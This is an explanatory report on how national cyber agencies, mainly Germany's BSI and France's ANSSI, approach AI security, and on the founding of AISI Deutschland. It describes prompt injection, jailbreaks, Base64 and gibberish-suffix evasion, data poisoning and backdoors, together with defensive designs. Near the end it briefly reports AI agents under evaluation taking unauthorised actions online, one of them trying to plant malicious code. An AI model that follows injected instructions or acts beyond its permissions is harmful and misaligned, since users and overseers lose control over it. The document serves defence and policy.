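# AI security work at the cyber and signals intelligence agencies of Germany, France, Canada, Australia and Singapore

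## What are these agencies, and what is AI security?

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and protecting other systems from attacks that use AI. It is narrower than AI safety, which covers serious harm from AI systems, including harm that involves no attacker, such as a system acting against its operators' intentions.

Five national agencies outside the United States and the United Kingdom work on AI security: Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), France's national cyber security agency (ANSSI), Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). All five were defending computer networks before their governments created, or planned, separate civilian institutes to test advanced AI models. The older agencies may have supplied technical skill where those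 institutes were small, late or missing.

### The five agencies

| Agency | Founded | Answers to | Staff | Collects foreign intelligence | Runs offensive cyber operations | Regulates or certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI (Germany) | 1991 | Federal Ministry of the Interior | about 1,700 | No | No | Both |
| ANSSI (France) | 2009 | Prime Minister, through the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | about 650 | No | No | Both |
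| CSE (Canada) | 1946 | Minister of National Defence | 4,178 | Yes | Yes | Certifies some products |
| ASD (Australia) | 1947 | Minister for Defence | more than 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Certifies some products |
| CSA (Singapore) | 2015 | Prime Minister's Office, under the management of the digital ministry | several hundred | No | No | Both |

The staff figures cover whole agencies, and most of those people do not work on AI. BSI's *organisational overview* gives the agency's founding date and ministry, and its recruitment notice *Desk Officer in the Critical Infrastructures Unit* (2026) gives its headcount. ANSSI's headcount comes from a 2025 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

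CSE and ASD are signals intelligence agencies. They collect intelligence from foreign communications and defend their own countries' networks. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* gives an example of the two jobs helping each other. In 2025 the agency's public-facing arm, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, noticed a phishing campaign (fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords or plant malicious software) against federal institutions. CSE's intelligence staff analysed the campaign and identified the tools behind it. The agency used this knowledge to run a cyber operation that disrupted the attackers' infrastructure and made it harder for them to keep targeting Canadians. Canadian law forbids CSE to aim such operations at Canadians or anyone in Canada. The Minister of National Defence must approve each one, and an operation that disrupts a foreign threat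 before it does harm also needs the consent of the Minister of Foreign Affairs.

None of the three civil agencies could have handled all of that case alone. In Germany, BSI issues warnings, minimum standards and recommendations, while a separate Federal Intelligence Service gathers information abroad (Zinn, *Germany is reinforcing its digital defences*, 2026). France keeps its cyber defence command in the armed forces ministry. People do move between the civil and military sides. General Emmanuel Naëgelen, who has led that command since 2025, was ANSSI's deputy director general for the four years before, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 75* (2026).

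Germany slightly changed its own division of powers in November 2026, when the Bundestag, the lower house, adopted a law on "active cyber defence". The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, then approved it (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026). A news summary, *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026), lists BSI and two federal police forces together as receiving powers to redirect traffic and to read, delete or modify data. The bill that the government introduced in June, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), divides these powers between the agencies. Under the bill, BSI may order more kinds of service provider to redirect harmful traffic, and it may send in response teams where an intruder has planted a backdoor in preparation for a later attack. The Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police may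 access the machines behind an attack and read, delete or change data there. The staffing estimates fit that division, with 264 new posts for the Criminal Police Office, 90 for the Federal Police and 21 for BSI.

BSI's larger growth is in regulation. A November 2025 law greatly increased the number of organisations with registration and reporting duties, according to E & M powernews' *Bundestag adopts national IT security law* (2025). A further draft law would make BSI the supervisor of internet-connected products. Seyfferth's *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz* (2026) puts the number of posts for this at 141, nearly seven times what the cyber defence bill allots BSI. ANSSI also applies French cyber security rules, and its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) has a chapter on them. CSA enforces Singapore's Cybersecurity Act against the operators of critical systems and runs a security labelling scheme for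 consumer devices. CSE and ASD certify some security products but mostly give advice.

These duties reward different skills. Staff at a signals intelligence agency practise breaking into systems, and they may learn what a foreign attacker is planning from the attacker's own communications. They have good reason to keep their methods secret, because a target who learns of a method will block it. But when an agency saves a flaw for its own operations, that flaw also stays unpatched in its own country. A civil agency relies mostly on other people to get results. Companies report incidents to it, follow its standards and buy products it has certified, and 1,263 organisations joined ANSSI's national crisis exercise in 2025. It therefore has to explain itself in public and needs tests that an outside auditor can repeat. For these reasons, civil agencies probably publish more about how AI systems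 fail, while signals agencies probably know more about who is attacking those systems.

### Three kinds of work under one name

BSI and ANSSI divide the subject in almost the same way. BSI's page *Artificial Intelligence* lists security for AI, security with AI, and attacks driven by AI. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the cybersecurity of AI, cybersecurity through AI, and cybersecurity in the face of AI. These are network defenders' categories, and they omit measuring what the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, can do. That task has become central as general-purpose models have improved, and a comparison with the AI institutes has to include it. The work then falls into securing AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and measuring frontier models.

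Securing an AI system means protecting the model, its training data, the software around it and any tools it can operate. BSI asks how someone could attack such a system and how anyone could demonstrate that it is protected. It considers that existing standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to modern AI. A reviewer can read an ordinary program line by line and find the instruction that causes a fault, but nobody can find a fault in a neural network by reading the millions or billions of numerical settings it acquired in training. Testers mostly have to feed the system inputs and observe its outputs, and it is unclear how many inputs are enough.

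When attackers use AI as a tool, their target is usually an ordinary network. BSI assesses that large language models lower the barriers to malicious activity and increase the efficiency and reach of attacks, for instance by helping attackers write malicious software and trick people. CSE adds that AI can shorten the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it. This area of work also includes defenders' use of AI to sort alerts or search code for flaws. Much of the work extends what the agencies already did (faster repairs, better monitoring, warnings to more organisations), and an agency can do it well without knowing much about how models work internally.

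To measure what a frontier model can do, testers set it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, and record how far it gets and with how much help. They need access to the model, sometimes before its developer releases it, along with computing power and people who can judge whether a failure reflects a real limit of the model or a badly designed test. The results also matter to network defenders, because if a model can find and exploit flaws without expert help, organisations have less time to repair their systems and many more people can attack them.

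This kind of measurement is the core work of an AI institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models and is usually called an AI safety institute or AI security institute. As Zinn describes it, Germany's planned institute would systematically assess the risks and opportunities of powerful models, exchange findings with similar bodies abroad and help develop common standards. Canada and Singapore have had institutes since 2024, and France since 2025. Australia announced one in 2025, due to open in 2026, and Germany's was still a plan in June 2026.

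### The basic attacks

Three attacks come up repeatedly in the agencies' publications. In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that makes a model behave wrongly. Suppose a car uses a camera and a neural network to recognise traffic signs, and an attacker puts a few small stickers on a stop sign. A human driver still sees a stop sign, but the network classifies it as a speed limit, and the car drives on. To find the right stickers, the attacker tries small changes, watches how the network's output shifts, and keeps the changes that push it towards the mistake.

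BSI has worked on traffic signs with Germany's technical inspection associations since 2019. Part of that work concerns accidents, such as bad weather, a damaged camera or a dirty sign. A system that withstands accidents may still fail against an attacker, who searches for the pattern that does the most damage. It can pass a test with a thousand dirty signs and still fail on one that somebody has deliberately altered, because random dirt is unlikely to form that pattern.

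BSI counts jailbreaks and prompt injection as evasion attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse.

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads as part of its work, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. For example, a manager might use an AI assistant to summarise their inbox. A stranger sends the manager an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The manager cannot see the line, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the email. If the assistant has permission to send mail, it may forward the contract.

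The weakness is hard to remove because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The damage depends largely on what the model can do. A model that only writes summaries will produce a bad summary, but an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction, can delete files or spend money. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore reduces the damage even when nobody can stop the injection.

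Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a spammer could target a spam filter that learns from its users' reports by opening thousands of accounts, sending them messages that contain a particular phrase, and marking every one as legitimate. The filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail, and the spammer then includes it in spam sent to everyone. The filter works as before on all other messages, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the problem. Inspecting incoming messages for tricks helps little because the fault is already in the filter. The defender has to know where the training data came from and who could have altered it.

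### What counts as technical depth

Explaining these attacks takes much less skill than carrying them out under controlled conditions, and an agency can publish a sound guide to AI security without having tested a model. Technical depth means the ability to do original testing, research or tool-building on AI, and only work the agency did itself is evidence of it.

Original experiments are good evidence because other researchers can repeat them and find the results wrong. Tools are good evidence if outsiders use them, since the agency doesn't control whether they do. The tools must also concern AI. CSE's open-source programs Clue and Assemblyline, which help analysts investigate incidents and examine malicious software, show solid engineering but not that CSE can test a language model. Hands-on model testing counts if the agency's own staff ran the model and recorded what happened. Dedicated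 specialists also count, but an agency's total headcount is a poor guide to them. BSI's Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019, is better evidence than the agency's 1,700 employees.

Compiled advice is weaker evidence, however useful it is to readers. BSI describes its developers' guide *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* as an account of the current state of research on attacks, so much of the knowledge in it comes from elsewhere. On the same web page, BSI lists an empirical study of the robustness of traffic sign recognition, which is stronger evidence. An agency can publish both, so counting its publications would mix the two kinds. Commissioned research falls between them, because the agency chose the question and had to judge the answer, but a contractor ran the experiment.

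A co-signature is even weaker evidence of an agency's own work, because agencies often put their names to guidance that a partner drafted, and readers can seldom tell who wrote which part. CSE reports its own and joint publications separately. In the year to March 2026, it published 41 guidance documents of its own, on all subjects, and 28 jointly with foreign partners. ANSSI lists three of its AI publications under "jointly led", so it claims to have done more than sign them, but not to have written them alone.

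Secrecy limits what the public can learn about this work. CSE calls its annual report an unclassified summary and says its intelligence staff use classified techniques. Civil agencies also withhold information. In 2025, members of the Bundestag asked about IT security posts across the German Interior Ministry's agencies, including BSI. In its reply that November, *Cybersicherheit und Stellenabbau im Bereich IT-Sicherheit im Geschäftsbereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2025), the government disclosed that about 300 posts were vacant but withheld other staffing details, threat analyses, the results of technical security checks and specifics of international cooperation. It would not deposit the withheld answers even in the parliament's secure reading room. It argued, in part, that attackers can now use AI to combine scattered public details into a plan of attack.

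Outsiders cannot credit an agency for classified work, but a thin public record does not prove that an agency lacks skill. The two signals agencies, CSE and ASD, have more to keep secret than BSI, ANSSI and CSA, so public evidence is likely to understate their skill by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

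## What did Germany's BSI do before the country had an AI institute?

In Seoul in May 2024, Germany endorsed an international statement supporting the creation of AI institutes, but it did not open its own until 31 August 2026. In the meantime, the federal government relied mainly on BSI. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, a news agency report from June 2026, says BSI had led the government's AI security work until then. BSI had begun that work years before the Seoul statement, with experiments on cryptographic chips and traffic signs. On language models, it mostly published warnings and guides.

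### Experiments on chips and traffic signs

BSI's clearest experimental success was in cryptography. A chip that encrypts data draws slightly more or less power depending on the numbers it is processing, and precise measurements of that power can sometimes reveal the secret key. The measurements are noisy, so machine learning helps. An evaluator typically records the power use of a chip with a known key during many encryptions, trains a model to recognise how the key affects the recordings, and then runs the model on recordings from a chip whose key is unknown. The Conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems holds a contest in this kind of analysis. According to BSI, its team used AI methods to win two individual disciplines in 2018 and came first overall in 2020.

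This is good evidence of skill, because BSI beat other teams working on the same problems. But the team was using AI to test conventional hardware, which doesn't require knowing how to protect a neural network from attack.

BSI and Germany's technical inspection associations were working out what to require of AI systems in vehicles. Such requirements are of little use unless someone can measure whether a car meets them, so BSI tested traffic sign recognition empirically. In this kind of test, the tester takes pictures that a network classifies correctly and gradually adds disturbances such as blur, rain or dirt until the network gets the sign wrong. This shows roughly how much of each disturbance the network can tolerate, which an inspector can compare with conditions on a real road.

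BSI also wrote about attacks more generally. In July 2020 it published an article in *Frontiers in Big Data* on the basic questions of IT security for AI applications. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) covered evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and backdoors in neural networks. Privacy attacks extract information from a finished model, while backdoors are weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model and can set off later. In BSI's example of a backdoor, the attacker adds wrongly labelled pictures that include a yellow sticky note to the training data, and the finished model makes the attacker's chosen mistake only when a yellow note appears.

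The 2022 study also gave guidelines for verifying and certifying neural networks. BSI describes the underlying project as an assessment of the state of research, so the study reviews existing research more than it reports new experiments. The same is true of BSI's studies of quantum machine learning and of using machine learning to find flaws in source code.

### Making AI auditable

In much of its AI work before 2026, BSI tried to write tests that auditors could apply. Its AI centre began with AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for cloud-based AI services. A hospital that rents an AI service, for example, cannot inspect the provider's data centre or training data, but it can use the catalogue to question the provider. BSI calls the criteria an initial basis for assessing security and revises them regularly.

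The agency had to decide for itself what a provider should have to show, which takes more judgement than summarising known attacks. However, writing good criteria does not prove that its staff could break into the systems the criteria cover.

BSI has also run yearly workshops with the association of inspection bodies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute on how far AI systems can be audited. The organisers and speakers summarised the results together in white papers in 2021 and 2022, so readers cannot tell which parts came from BSI and which from the invited experts.

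The BSI was more distinctive in arguing against a popular proposal to use "explainable AI" to check whether AI systems meet EU legal requirements, which are hard to verify. Many explainable AI methods run a second calculation after the model gives its answer, to estimate which parts of the input mattered most. Different methods can give different explanations for the same decision. Suppose a lender's model turns down applicants because of their postcode, and an auditor asks for explanations. If the lender may choose the method, it can pick one that points to income instead.

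BSI's 2025 white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, describes similar problems and questions whether explainability methods are reliable enough for official assessments. BSI wrote it partly for experts on the committees that are implementing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The paper offers no replacement test, but its warning is still useful to regulators.

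### Warnings about language models

BSI reacted quickly to the spread of chatbots. In just over three months in 2023, it published a developers' guide to attacks, a paper on large language models and a formal cyber security warning. BSI cautioned that the guide, *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023), could offer only a first introduction.

BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) was the boldest of the three warnings. It called indirect prompt injection an intrinsic vulnerability of language models built into other applications. Security agencies usually warn about a faulty version of a program and tell people to install the update, but there was no update for this weakness because it came from the way the models work. Companies were just starting to connect chatbots to email and the web, so the advice came early enough to affect how they designed their products.

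BSI kept revising its paper on language models. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) reorganised it in April 2024, eleven months after its first release. They moved the countermeasures into one chapter, since a single measure often helps with several risks, and added a table showing which measures address which risks. The paper later grew to include image and video generators, and BSI plans to extend it to other types, such as audio. It is meant for companies and public authorities that are considering using generative AI, and BSI describes its purpose as raising basic awareness.

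BSI also gave written answers to the German parliament, the Bundestag, and referred members to its language model paper for details. The members had also asked how Germany and the EU should deal with AI from countries that do not always share democratic values, a question that has little to do with attacks on computers. BSI answered that AI systems used in Germany or the EU should follow European laws and values, and it suggested ways to achieve this.

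### The November 2025 guide to evasion attacks

BSI returned to prompt injection and jailbreaks in *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. The guide is for developers and IT managers who run a ready-made model such as OpenAI's GPT, according to the agency's announcement, quoted in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025). They did not train the model and often cannot change it, so much of the advice concerns the software around it.

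The guide first divides attacks by the kind of text the attacker uses. Hussain's *Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary on a cloud company's blog, describes the two categories as coherent and incoherent text. Coherent attacks are readable sentences. The attacker may give the model an order, tell it to ignore its earlier instructions, or ask it to play a character who has no rules. The attacker can also spread the attempt over many messages that each look harmless.

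Incoherent attacks use text that makes no sense to a human reader. An attacker can write a request in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, so that a filter for forbidden words misses it but the model may still decode it. An attacker can also add a string of apparent gibberish to the end of a request, finding the string by trial and error, much like the stickers for a stop sign.

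The division is useful for defence. A filter can learn to flag gibberish because it looks odd, but a polite English sentence in an email is harder to flag because it looks like ordinary email text.

BSI also sorts attacks by the attacker's aim and position, the component attacked, where the text enters the system, and any disguise. Text can enter through the user's prompt, the user's data, or logs and databases that the model can read. For example, an attacker might put an instruction into a request to a company's website. The web server logs the request, and an AI assistant that later searches the log for errors will read the instruction. Disguises include invisible lettering, instructions in a file's metadata, and compressed archives.

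There are four levels of defence. The table shows how they apply to the manager whose email assistant reads a hidden instruction to forward a contract.

| Level | Main measures | Effect in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| System and model | Filters before and after the model; structured prompts; further training of the model | A filter may catch the hidden order, or stop the outgoing message that contains the contract |
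| Data and execution | Isolated processes; minimum permissions | The assistant cannot open the folder where the contract is |
| External interaction | Safer designs; a minimum of possible actions | The model that reads strangers' emails cannot send any |
| Organisation | Labels and reasons for what the model produces; plans for incidents | Staff can find out why a message went out and know what to do next |

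At the first level, a structured prompt uses tags or special markers to separate the developer's instructions from outside material. This helps, but a clever attacker may still get the model to ignore the markers.

The designs at the third level give stronger protection because they depend less on the model's judgement. One uses two models. The first reads the stranger's email but has no tools, and the second can send mail but never reads the email. The second model can ask for a summary and pass it to the manager without reading it. A hidden order can still corrupt the summary, but it cannot reach the model that sends mail. In another design, "plan-then-execute", the model breaks its task into steps that the system can check. If it sets those steps before reading any outside text, a hidden order cannot easily add a new one.

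Both designs have drawbacks. A manager may want the assistant to read an email and decide what to do about it, but an assistant can't do this if outside text is never allowed to influence its actions. So companies will be tempted to loosen the restrictions where an assistant would be most useful.

BSI suggests a basic set of three measures for everyone: structured prompts, strict limits on the actions a model can trigger, and labels and reasons for its data and actions. Only the first makes the model harder to manipulate. The second limits the damage, and the third helps people notice and trace it. In its announcement, BSI claims only that the measures can make attacks harder or reduce potential damage. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes the guide as saying "there is no single bullet proof solution" for these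 attacks.

BSI's guide draws its findings from public sources and is not exhaustive, according to the description in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), which says the guide's added value lies particularly in its systematic treatment of countermeasures. The guide's makers did check that existing tools or software libraries already contain the measures, which spares readers advice they could not carry out. That check does not show how often a given filter stops a given attack. Measuring that would require running the attacks against real models.

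### People, places and partners

BSI has had an office on the campus of Saarland University in Saarbrücken since 2021. The office has about 30 staff, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a talk by one of BSI's AI officers. It has two AI units. One works on the security of AI, and the other on methods for assessing AI systems and on consumer protection. Saarbrücken suits them because it also has a large cyber security research centre, CISPA, and a branch of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI).

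Thirty people would be less than 2 percent of BSI's workforce. BSI probably has more AI specialists than that, because it says that many of its teams work on AI, but there seems to be no public total for the whole agency and no separate AI budget. The UK AI Security Institute employs more than 250 people, according to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. The Saarbrücken office's staff also have to divide their time among standards, new attacks, defensive uses of AI and consumer products. Kühn ended his talk by asking other countries' agencies for joint publications, exchanges of expertise and perhaps staff placements.

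BSI's partners abroad were mostly in cyber security. Its AI staff worked with the EU and NATO and in a G7 cyber security group, and they wrote a paper with ANSSI on zero trust designs for language models. BSI had much less of a place among those who measure frontier models. The AI institutes had their own network, and Germany had no institute to bring to it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) cites joint statements with Britain and France which indicate that the new German institute is meant to join that network.

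### How AISI Deutschland began

Some Germans asked for an institute well before the government decided on one. By March 2025, Kira, a German centre that studies AI risks, was lobbying for an independent scientific body that would not regulate, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kira's entry in the parliament's lobby register. A group of researchers published a broader design for an institute that October.

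The subject became urgent in 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in operating systems. The German government did not have access at first, and people publicly debated what such a model could do to the country's banks. Bitkom argued that the government did not know in enough detail what frontier models could do. Bitkom wanted a new institute and so had reason to emphasize this lack of knowledge, but BSI's published work supports its claim. The agency had explained how people attack language models and how to defend them, which is a different task from measuring how dangerous a new model is.

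On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to create the institute. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute would pool the government's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks. According to Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion site, the digital and interior ministries set it up together under the name AISI Deutschland. A digital ministry spokesperson said in early August that the core of the institute was already working, and the government announced the opening in Berlin on 31 August.

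The institute has begun as what the government calls a virtual institution, built on the existing capacities of two agencies. BSI covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, covers safety. The Network Agency coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), so it has a reason to employ people who understand AI products. It is still a less obvious choice than BSI, because enforcing product rules differs from studying whether a model might act against its operators' intentions. BSI brought years of work on attacks to the institute, and there is less sign of comparable safety research at the Network Agency.

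Berlin was chosen mainly because it is close to the federal government. Saarland, Bavaria and several cities had also wanted the institute, and Saarland's premier had offered to help with the rent. Saarbrücken had the stronger technical claim, because BSI's AI units were already there beside the research centres. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because they expect the institute to spend much of its time briefing ministries, sometimes at short notice and with classified material. The government has promised a larger second phase but has not yet said where it will be.

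### The argument over its design

Nearly everyone agrees that AISI Deutschland should not be a regulator. Bitkom and Kira asked for this, and BSI has confirmed it. People disagree about what the institute should study.

Bitkom wants the institute to work only on frontier models and their effects on national security and sovereignty. It lists offensive cyber skills, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), a proposal by the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), focuses on cyber attacks that use AI and calls for German and European systems to detect and stop them.

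Researchers at DFKI want a much wider remit. Wählisch (2026) says in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that they would include privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in hiring, hospitals and policing. Three DFKI researchers and four from other institutions wrote a detailed plan for an institute. One of them, Kevin Baum, describes it in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* as an umbrella organisation connected to industry, science, AI developers and authorities such as BSI, because he fears that another separate centre would add to the fragmentation.

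The narrow remit makes more sense, at least for the first few years, because Germany has authorities for many of the everyday harms that the wider remit would cover, but had very little capacity to test frontier models. A small institute that tried to do everything could easily end up writing general reports, which BSI already did well. Bitkom is not neutral, though that does not make its argument wrong. It represents more than 2,300 companies, many of which sell digital products and would be happy to keep another official body out of their affairs.

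The government has so far avoided choosing how broad the institute's remit should be. Pralle and colleagues read the Security Council's decision as mainly about cyber security, but the later announcement also covers AI's opportunities and the transfer of findings to business and civil society. This uncertainty could discourage developers from sharing unreleased models, since they want to know what the institute will be allowed to do with the results in three years' time. Some may already hesitate because both parent agencies have enforcement powers.

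The proposals differ less on funding. They range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, roughly in line with the UK institute's £66 million. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million annually after that. It would release the money in stages, and only as the institute hires excellent people. This is a good condition, because an institute with a large budget and no experts would probably spend the money on contractors.

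Pay is a harder problem than the budget because a German rule against preferential treatment generally bars federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. AI researchers who can test frontier models can earn far more at a company, so even with €75 million, the institute could be unable to make them a competitive offer. Bitkom therefore wants an exemption written into law.

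Bitkom and Pralle et al. both propose turning the institute into a federally owned limited company. SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, is a precedent. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide when compelling reasons justify higher pay. It can also manage 30 percent of its yearly federal funding flexibly and carry that money into the next year. This flexibility would suit an institute whose plans may change whenever a developer releases a new model. The government would still appoint the director and could give instructions and demand information.

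The company form alone would not bring these freedoms, as Pralle and colleagues point out. Parliament gave them to SPRIND in a special law and would have to do something similar again. It is unclear whether an ordinary public authority could get the same exemptions. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

Wählisch is more concerned about what happens after a test. Even if the institute finds that a model can help an amateur attack a power station, it cannot order the developer to do anything, so someone has to decide in advance when BSI, the Network Agency or the EU's AI Office must step in, and when to tell the public. He also wants strict controls on the tests themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert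 malicious code into a real software project. The testers had given the agent internet access and were not actively watching it. The UK institute is well funded and had three years' experience, so a new institute that is borrowing its staff could make the same mistake.

### The first months, and a complaint from BSI

AISI Deutschland had little to show in public by early December 2026, with apparently no published staff figure or model evaluation. The digital ministry has described exchanges with the French and British institutes and the EU's AI Office. In September, senior officials from BSI and the Network Agency joined a deputy director of the UK institute on a panel in Berlin, *Building a German AI Security Institute* (AI & Data Summit, 2026). The German institute had had only three months, and it may have given the government confidential advice, but Germany still depends heavily on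 what partner institutes abroad are willing to share.

BSI has meanwhile become more outspoken. In October 2026 its president, Claudia Plattner, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that the leading American and Chinese AI developers paid far too little attention to the security of their systems. Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit* reports that she was responding to a series of security incidents caused by uncontrolled AI agents. She said developers had to prevent such attacks or answer for the consequences, which might include questions of liability.

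In its evasion guide a year earlier, BSI had told operators of language models how to protect themselves. Plattner now put the main responsibility on the companies that make the models. She wanted rules that go beyond voluntary promises and start from technical facts about each agent: what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. An email assistant's owner can limit its permissions, but someone whose computer is attacked by a stranger's agent cannot limit that agent's permissions and may not be able to find out who owns it.

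Plattner also called for a body to check that developers follow the rules. AISI Deutschland cannot do this as currently designed, because the government has kept regulation out of its mandate.

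## What does ANSSI contribute to France's AI institute?

France opened its AI institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, nineteen months before Germany. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. Researchers and engineers from four public bodies work together under its name, including ANSSI, France's cyber security agency, which has been a member from the start.

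ANSSI wrote about the security of generative AI before INESIA existed and kept publishing under its own name afterwards. Its contribution to the institute is therefore fairly easy to identify, more so than what the institute itself added.

### Four members and two supervisors

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the Prime Minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. ANSSI was already part of the General Secretariat, so it has the same superiors for its INESIA work as for its other work. Besides ANSSI, the members are Inria (the national research institute for computer science), LNE (the national laboratory for measurement and testing) and PEReN (a government team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital services).

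| Member | What it brings | Public record on AI |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | Knowledge of attacks and defences | Guide for generative AI (2024), crisis exercise (2025), threat assessment (2026) |
| Inria | Academic research | €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation |
| LNE | Repeatable testing | More than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems |
| PEReN | Data science for regulators | Joint cyber evaluation report and joint privacy tool, both with ANSSI and Inria |

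LNE has by far the longest record of testing. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations over more than 15 years, covering language processing, image processing and robotics. It published that figure ten days after INESIA opened, so the evaluations can't be credited to the institute. The figure is also limited evidence about security, because a test of ordinary reliability need not involve an attacker.

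Inria mainly contributes research. In October 2026 it launched a programme to evaluate the security and reliability of AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports €13.5 million in funding for Inria's programme, less than a quarter of the smallest yearly budget anyone proposed for the German institute.

There seems to be no public figure for INESIA's staff or budget. LNE mentions support from France 2030, a large state investment plan, without giving an amount. In December 2026, the government assigned €130 million of a €200 million cyber security plan to AI for digital defence, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : 130 M€ fléchés vers l'IA défensive* (2026). That plan pays for France's cyber defences in general, including telecoms security and new cryptography, so the €130 million is not INESIA's budget.

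INESIA presented its work at a science day on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cyber attacks, AI agents, chemical and biological risks, and the manipulation of information. On cyber attacks, the researchers measure how far a model can help someone attack a computer system. On chemical and biological risks, they measure how much sensitive knowledge a model gives away. All four subjects concern national security, which suits ANSSI better than LNE. They do not include ordinary reliability, which LNE knows best and had listed among the institute's missions in 2025.

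### The 2024 rules for generative AI

ANSSI's most useful work for other organisations is *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2024), published nine months before INESIA was created. It is for companies and public bodies that want a language model to summarise documents, answer questions or write code. ANSSI treats such a system as ordinary business software that needs all the usual protection, then adds rules for the parts that are new.

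Elsewhere, ANSSI says that an AI system can be vulnerable in its individual components, its architecture, and its integration with the organisation's other systems. Many of the guide's rules concern the last two. This is sensible because an organisation that downloads or rents a model usually cannot fix the model itself but can decide what to connect it to.

If a company wants an assistant that answers employees' questions from its internal files, ANSSI would have the company analyze the risks before anyone trains a model. The analysis covers outside software libraries and data sources, as well as the jobs the company leaves to suppliers. A supplier who trains the model could plant a backdoor in it, so the company may want to have the model audited or keep it away from critical work.

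The company then has to secure training, deployment and daily use separately. It might train the model in a public cloud and run it on its own machines, with different people in charge of each. If it protected only the finished service, an attacker could still alter the training data or put a backdoor in the code before deployment.

Access rights are a harder problem. A language model can draw on anything in its training data, as well as on documents the system looks up to help it answer. If the training data included salary files, an intern with no access to those files might still learn a director's salary by asking the right question. ANSSI therefore wants the system's answers to respect each user's need to know. The system can check permissions each time it looks up a document, but enforcing them is much harder for anything the model has already learned, which is a good reason to keep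 sensitive files out of training.

ANSSI's example architecture places filters before and after the model, so an attack that gets past the first may still fail at the second. ANSSI also wants connections to other software to be secure and limited to what the work requires, and it wants a person to be able to control the critical ones. In one of its attack scenarios, somebody who controls a plugin inserts malicious code into an email the assistant has written. Colleagues are likely to trust the email because it comes from inside the company, and the attack can then spread.

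ANSSI tells organisations to have people review any code a model writes and to scan it regularly with automatic tools, taking special care over sensitive modules. Otherwise an attacker who can influence the model could plant flaws in every application it helps to write. ANSSI also tells organisations to protect the model's parameters, partly because an attacker who knows them can prepare better attacks. It forbids sending sensitive data to public services such as ChatGPT or DeepL.

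These are good rules, and several are similar to what BSI recommended in its evasion guide a year and a half later. ANSSI labels the guide an original production and separately mentions co-signing a British document in 2023, so there is little doubt that ANSSI wrote this one itself. But the guide contains only design advice, with no experiments. ANSSI took its three families of attack (manipulation, infection and exfiltration) from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

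Campus Cyber, a French centre that brings together security companies and public bodies, wrote an implementation guide without INESIA, based on ANSSI's recommendations and its own working group's experience.

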